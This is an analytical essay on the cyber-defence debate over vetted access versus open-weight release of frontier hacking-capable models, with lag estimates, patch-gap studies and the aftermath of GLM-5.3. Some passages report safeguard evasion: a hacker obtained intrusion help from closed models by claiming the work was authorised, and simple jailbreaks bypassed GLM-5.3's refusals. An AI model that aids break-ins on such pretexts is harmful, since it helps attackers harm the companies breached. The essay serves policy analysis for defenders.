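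OpenAI says Codex Security, its tool for checking code, has contributed to more than 3,000 fixes for critical and high-severity flaws. Counting fixes is more useful than counting discoveries, because a flaw that defenders have found but not fixed is still there when attackers get an equally good model. Neither company has shown how many of the same flaws a team with an open-weight model would have found. Without that comparison, the results show that AI helps defenders, but not that vetted access helps them more than open release would.

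Anthropic and OpenAI also have a commercial interest in the head-start argument, because they sell the models it would keep closed. Glasswing participants could use Mythos Preview for $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text), and Anthropic committed $100 million in usage credits. In September OpenAI announced $1 billion in subsidised access, training and other support for essential services in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). This support helps defenders who could not otherwise pay, but it also wins customers for the companies. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described AI companies as a new centre of power because they help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools.

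### Whom vetting leaves out

Advocates of open weights reply that an approved list will always miss people who need help. The programmes have become more open to individuals since the spring, and volunteers who maintain free software can now apply to both companies. But independent researchers still cannot get Anthropic's Red Team Access, however good their record, and volunteers who would rather not prove their identity to an American company have no way to get access.

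For small institutions, the lack of staff is a bigger problem than the lack of weights. OpenAI accepts that many hospitals, school districts and water utilities lack the capacity to run advanced cyber models themselves, and plans to reach them through security firms and other intermediaries. Since June it has let approved vendors build its models into services for their customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). TechInformed noted that this shifts more of the oversight risk onto the intermediaries. Using intermediaries is still probably more realistic than expecting a school district to run a large open-weight model.

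The objection is stronger for defenders outside the United States. Before the October change, only certain US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. In its April plan, OpenAI promised to extend access to allies "over time", and it has since formed partnerships with other countries, including Australia. But a ministry or power company abroad still has to trust that neither the provider nor the US government will withdraw access, and the June shutdown of Mythos 5 gave it reason to doubt that.

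Vetting may also be too slow in an emergency, as Hugging Face found, and approved defenders still have to send their data to the provider. An investigator most needs to analyse the log of the intrusion, which the provider's system could well flag for human review.

### Local models without public weights

One compromise is private hosting, in which a provider runs a closed model in an isolated environment for a single customer and keeps no record of its use. This would meet most concerns about confidentiality, but it would undermine the purpose of vetted access because the provider could not detect misuse. OpenAI warns that it may limit zero data retention for its more permissive models, especially when customers use them through another company's platform. Anthropic has required data retention for its verification programme.

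Hosted models can give defenders some of the control they would get from open weights. Customers who use Mythos-class models through Amazon's or Google's cloud must switch data retention on, but the stored data stays in their own cloud environment, according to Anthropic. In November, Anthropic brought Mythos 5.2 to GovCloud, Amazon's separate cloud for US government work, for verified public-sector teams, according to *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities* (2026). These arrangements can settle where the data is held, but they don't help a team whose rules forbid any outside cloud, and the provider can still refuse requests or switch the model off.

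Licensing the weights to vetted defenders would solve those problems too, since the defenders would run the model on their own machines. De Gregorio proposes a variation in which developers publish the core of a model but license its most sensitive parts, such as those related to offensive hacking, to users who pass identity checks. He calls this technically challenging.

Under licensing, a single leak makes the weights public. If each licence holder independently had a 1% chance of leaking them in a given year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 40% with 50 holders and about 87% with 200, roughly the size Glasswing reached in June. OpenAI describes preventing unauthorised access to a model and its weights as one of the most important safety controls, so it is unlikely to give its strongest weights to hundreds of customers.

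A leak of licensed weights matters less if attackers can already download an equally good model. Licensing therefore suits specialised models and those somewhat behind the best, which may be enough for reading logs or checking code. A hospital group or a national response team could license a capable model to run locally, so their need for one does not show that its weights must be public. The second premise of the defender access argument is more convincing for defenders no company would license a model to, such as volunteers, researchers in countries under sanctions and firms too small to be worth a contract.

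## Where the two sides disagree and what the evidence shows

Keeping the strongest models closed helps defenders only until attackers can download a model that is as good. Researchers have measured how long that takes, but they know much less about how defenders use that time and whether attackers wait until then to act.

### How long a head start lasts

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published its first figures on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the two kinds of model on 70 narrow hacking tasks. The easiest tasks suit someone with a technical background but little security knowledge, and the hardest require ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best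 closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, matched a closed model five months older.

AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then stalled. On average, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. It treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't sustain a long plan.

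The open-weight models were also cheaper. On tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. Low prices help both defenders and attackers, but perhaps attackers more, since an attacker who doesn't care which company he breaks into can afford a model that usually fails.

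AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, which greatly limits what we can conclude about how dangerous these models are in practice. It has less effect on the estimated lag between open and closed models, because both were tested under the same easy conditions.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a similar lag. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model's hacking ability close to that of Opus 4.6, again a lag of four months. GLM-5.2 was much further behind the newest closed models. On ExploitBench, a test of building working attacks from known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it earned 21% of the available marks, against 38% for Opus 4.8 and 57% for Mythos Preview.

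In October, the research group Epoch AI gave a longer estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026). Lee and Barry measured GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, with a different set of tests, so the longer estimate doesn't necessarily mean that the lag grew over the summer. The choice of tests affects the result. CAISI found GLM-5.2 further behind in general ability (about six months) than in hacking, while Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average general lag of four months, shorter than Epoch AI's figure for hacking.

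The way researchers measure the lag also adds some noise. They look for an older closed model with the same score as the open-weight model and count the months between the two. Closed models improve in jumps, and AISI saw one of the largest in April with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. An open-weight model that scores just below the closed models after a jump is matched with one from before it, so a small difference in score can add months to the lag.

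Anthropic's own comparison points to the short end of the range. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, is strong at building complete attacks without human help. GLM-5.3's weights came out less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic has a commercial reason to stress the danger of a free rival, but the comparison also implies a shorter head start for its own customers.

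### Whether defenders can use the time

A few months is long enough to fix a browser, but a fix can itself help attackers, because anyone can find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested how well Anthropic's models could build exploits from 18 security fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine. The median patch gap, the time between a fix becoming public and reaching users, was 19 days. Mythos Preview built eight working exploits in about 12 hours, the first in just under an hour, while Opus 4.8 built two. The researchers attacked only the engine, not the full browser, and a real attacker would still have to find victims and avoid detection.

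Firefox is close to the best case for defenders because it updates itself. Xiao and colleagues also tested Mythos Preview on 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public, and it produced eight complete attacks at about $2,000 each. They note that Microsoft's automatic update service typically needs seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a customer's machines and forces a restart only on day 11. Much business software takes many weeks or months to patch.

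Suppose that finding a flaw, fixing it and installing the fix takes 60 days (an invented figure), and that open models lag closed ones by 120 to 210 days (AISI's range of four to seven months, at 30 days a month). A defender who gets the closed model on day 0 finishes on day 60, which is 60 to 150 days before attackers can download a comparable model. A defender without early access starts on the same day as the attackers and stays exposed for 60 days.

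That calculation assumes attackers have no access to a closed model. The second row of the table removes that assumption, and the last column adds the alternative that advocates of open weights prefer.

| Days a flaw stays open to attackers who have the model | Defender with early access | Defender without early access | Any defender, if the weights are public from day 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers wait for an open-weight model | 0 | 60 | 60 |
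| Attackers use the closed model from day 0 | 60 | 180 to 270 | 60 |

Whether vetted access is better than open release depends largely on how easily attackers can use closed models. If attackers can't use them and have to wait for comparable tools, vetted access is at least as good as open release for all defenders. If attackers can use them right away, vetted access is no better for approved defenders and much worse for other defenders, who face AI-equipped attackers for four to seven months before they get comparable tools.

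Attackers can sometimes get help from closed models despite their safeguards. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a hacker in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He had little skill and left his résumé on the server he used for the attacks. He told the models that the work was authorised. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine.

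Those were ordinary public models, though, and safeguards have become stricter. Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against safeguarded Claude models. The table's second row therefore probably fits older closed models better than Mythos, which Anthropic gave only to approved users. It may also fit a government that can steal access or build its own model.

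Critics of open release would also say that the illustration's 60 days is far too short for equipment that owners rarely update. If the work takes 300 days, even a defender with early access finishes 90 to 180 days after attackers catch up. Advocates would say that few defenders start on day 0. An organisation that joined Project Glasswing in June, about 60 days after its launch, would finish only 0 to 90 days before attackers catch up.

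On the other hand, people without early access can benefit from someone else's. Mozilla fixed 271 Firefox flaws that Mythos had found, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. Those fixes protect anyone who installs the update. Mozilla's Bobby Holley argued that cheap discovery favours defenders in the long run, because attackers profit from flaws that only months of costly human effort can uncover. Other people's access helps with shared software, but not with a program that a hospital or a bank wrote for itself.

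The illustration also covers only flaws that exist on day 0. Developers keep adding code and publishing fixes, so once an open-weight model can use those fixes to develop exploits, the patch gap matters again with every release.

### Whether harm followed the release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is a test case for the defender access argument. Z.ai trained the model specifically to find software flaws and considered it capable enough to withhold the weights for two weeks while it strengthened safeguards. Selected security partners had access during that time. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai reported a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, which was higher than the scores of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, it ranked third behind those two models. Z.ai called the model an "open shield" for defenders and said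 its GLM models had already found more than 2,400 flaws. It published the weights on 25 August, three days early, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*.

Independent testers confirmed that the model is capable but found it less reliable than expected from the scores. The security firm Irregular had it attempt 13 multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was Irregular's best result for an openly available model.

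Epoch AI's researchers then tested GLM-5.3 on the patch gap. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report that the model compromised all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, using only information that was public when each version came out. A user could lose files and saved passwords just by visiting a web page. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, and no provider's safeguards blocked the attacks. In June, Xiao and colleagues had needed Mythos Preview to get eight exploits against part of the browser, whereas by October GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, was compromising the whole browser.

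The $1,000 figure excludes preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work in total, including building a realistic test environment. They spent about the same on Chrome and failed, although they don't regard that as strong evidence that Chrome is safe. Their attacks on the latest Firefox versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after the researchers reported it. They make no claim about the overall offence-defence balance.

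Test results don't show what criminals actually do with a model. After GLM-5.2 came out in June, hackers on Russian-language forums discussed how easily they could get round its refusals. But Jason Baker of the security firm GuidePoint told Axios, in *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, that much of the AI-made malware in circulation wasn't very good. In mid-September, three weeks after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, Sanabria (2026) wrote in *There’s now a Cyber Weapon Index* that he had seen no increase in attacks that use previously unknown flaws. He guessed that criminals were doing well enough with known ones.

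A few weeks before the end of October, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects AI, argued that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos and that little had changed more than a month after its release, which he took as a sign that critics had exaggerated. He said the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos had become open-weight in April. He expected incidents to accelerate, but without a sudden change in the level of risk. He also pointed out that his opponents had in effect made a prediction that events could prove wrong.

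"Black October" followed, with a burst of security news centred on 21 and 22 October, much of it about flaws that researchers had disclosed. *PHP2Shell* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes two critical flaws in PHP, a language behind a large share of websites. Developers scheduled emergency fixes after the details leaked. GitLab, a platform for storing and managing code, fixed a flaw that had the maximum severity score of 10 and affected 12 years of releases, according to *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (The Hacker News, 2026). *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) also lists Linux flaws that someone posted in the wrong group chat.

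A flaw can be disclosed without being attacked, and disclosure can be a sign that defenders are finding problems first. But it also gives attackers a chance to exploit the flaw before defenders fix it. In September, attackers began exploiting a different GitLab flaw one day after it became public (Arghire, 2026, *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure*). In October, someone tried to exploit the new flaw against the makers of Alpine Linux, an operating system. The makers rebuilt their server and found that upgrading GitLab had not been enough, because the flaw remained in the server's copy of the programming language Ruby (The Hacker News, 2026, *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw*).

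Other events that week were successful attacks. Le Fil IA's *[AINews] Octobre noir* (2026), an AI-written digest and so a weak source, lists a password stealer hidden in a release of LiteLLM, a tool for connecting software to language models, and the theft of more than 320,000 accounts from the hosting company Zeabur. It also says Microsoft blamed a China-aligned group for an intrusion that used ARTEX, an open framework for AI-driven break-ins. Axios reported in August that attackers used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government.

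These last two cases come closest to showing harm from open weights, but they don't establish it. An agent framework, the software that directs a model, can often direct a hosted model. Nobody seems to have publicly traced any of the October attacks to an open-weight model, but that is only modest reassurance because such links are hard to establish. In one discovery where the digest does name a model, a researcher said that Claude, a closed model, had broken the weak keys of an Indian company that issues security certificates.

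In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his forecast but admits to being nervous about it. He no longer thinks "fine" is the right word for what he now calls a forced change in how the industry works with software, which will be expensive and take hard work. He still distinguishes technology companies working overtime from public infrastructure going down, and he notes that an exploit like Epoch AI's is only one step in an attack.

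The revised forecast fits the evidence so far, though only two months have passed. His claim about April is harder to defend. By the time GLM-5.3 appeared, Glasswing's partners had been searching for flaws with Mythos Preview for more than four months, and Mozilla had made its 271 fixes. If that work helped keep the aftermath mild, the aftermath doesn't show that releasing the same abilities in April would have done as little harm.

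### Whether restriction could work

The most capable open-weight models come from China, so a US rule against publishing weights might achieve little. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated on 3 December that the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed models in general ability, while the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. If the models rank the same way in hacking ability, attackers would lose almost nothing if Ergo disappeared, but defenders who can't use Chinese models would lose their best open-weight option. A restriction would have more effect if it applied to an American model that was ahead of Kimi and GLM.

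Uren, writing for Lawfare in June, calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". He argues that severe guardrails and export bans on closed models won't achieve much either, because open-weight models are already good enough for routine hacking and will keep improving. He says governments should put their effort into better security and prepare for a world in which everyone can run a model like Mythos on a desktop computer.

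That is a good argument against permanent denial but a weaker one against delay, which is what most critics of open release want. AISI values the lag as preparation time, and the improvements Uren recommends will take years in some places, so his advice is easier to follow if the lag is long. An open-weight model with Mythos-like abilities arrived over the summer, within two months of his article, which supports him on one point. But Mozilla was able to do useful work before that model arrived.

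American companies may be able to affect the length of the lag. Researchers at the security firm Graphistry told Axios that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, meaning that Z.ai trained it on those models' output. Z.ai did not respond to Axios, and the claim is unproven. If it is correct, closed laboratories could slow open-weight rivals by better guarding their own models' output, without any new law on weights.

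Chinese developers can also choose to wait, as Z.ai did, though its two-week delay ended after 11 days. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, so 11 days covers at least one release of each. But it is shorter than the 19-day patch gap that Xiao and colleagues measured, and far too short for a hospital to patch its systems. A longer pause would need either more caution from Z.ai's competitors or an agreement between governments, and Saxe doubts that the United States and China could reach one.

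To narrow the patch gap in the meantime, Ament and colleagues advise software makers to keep security fixes private until the fixes are ready to ship, and to move them from test versions to users faster. This helps whichever model an attacker uses, but keeping fixes private means that open-source projects hide some of their work from outside programmers who might have checked it.
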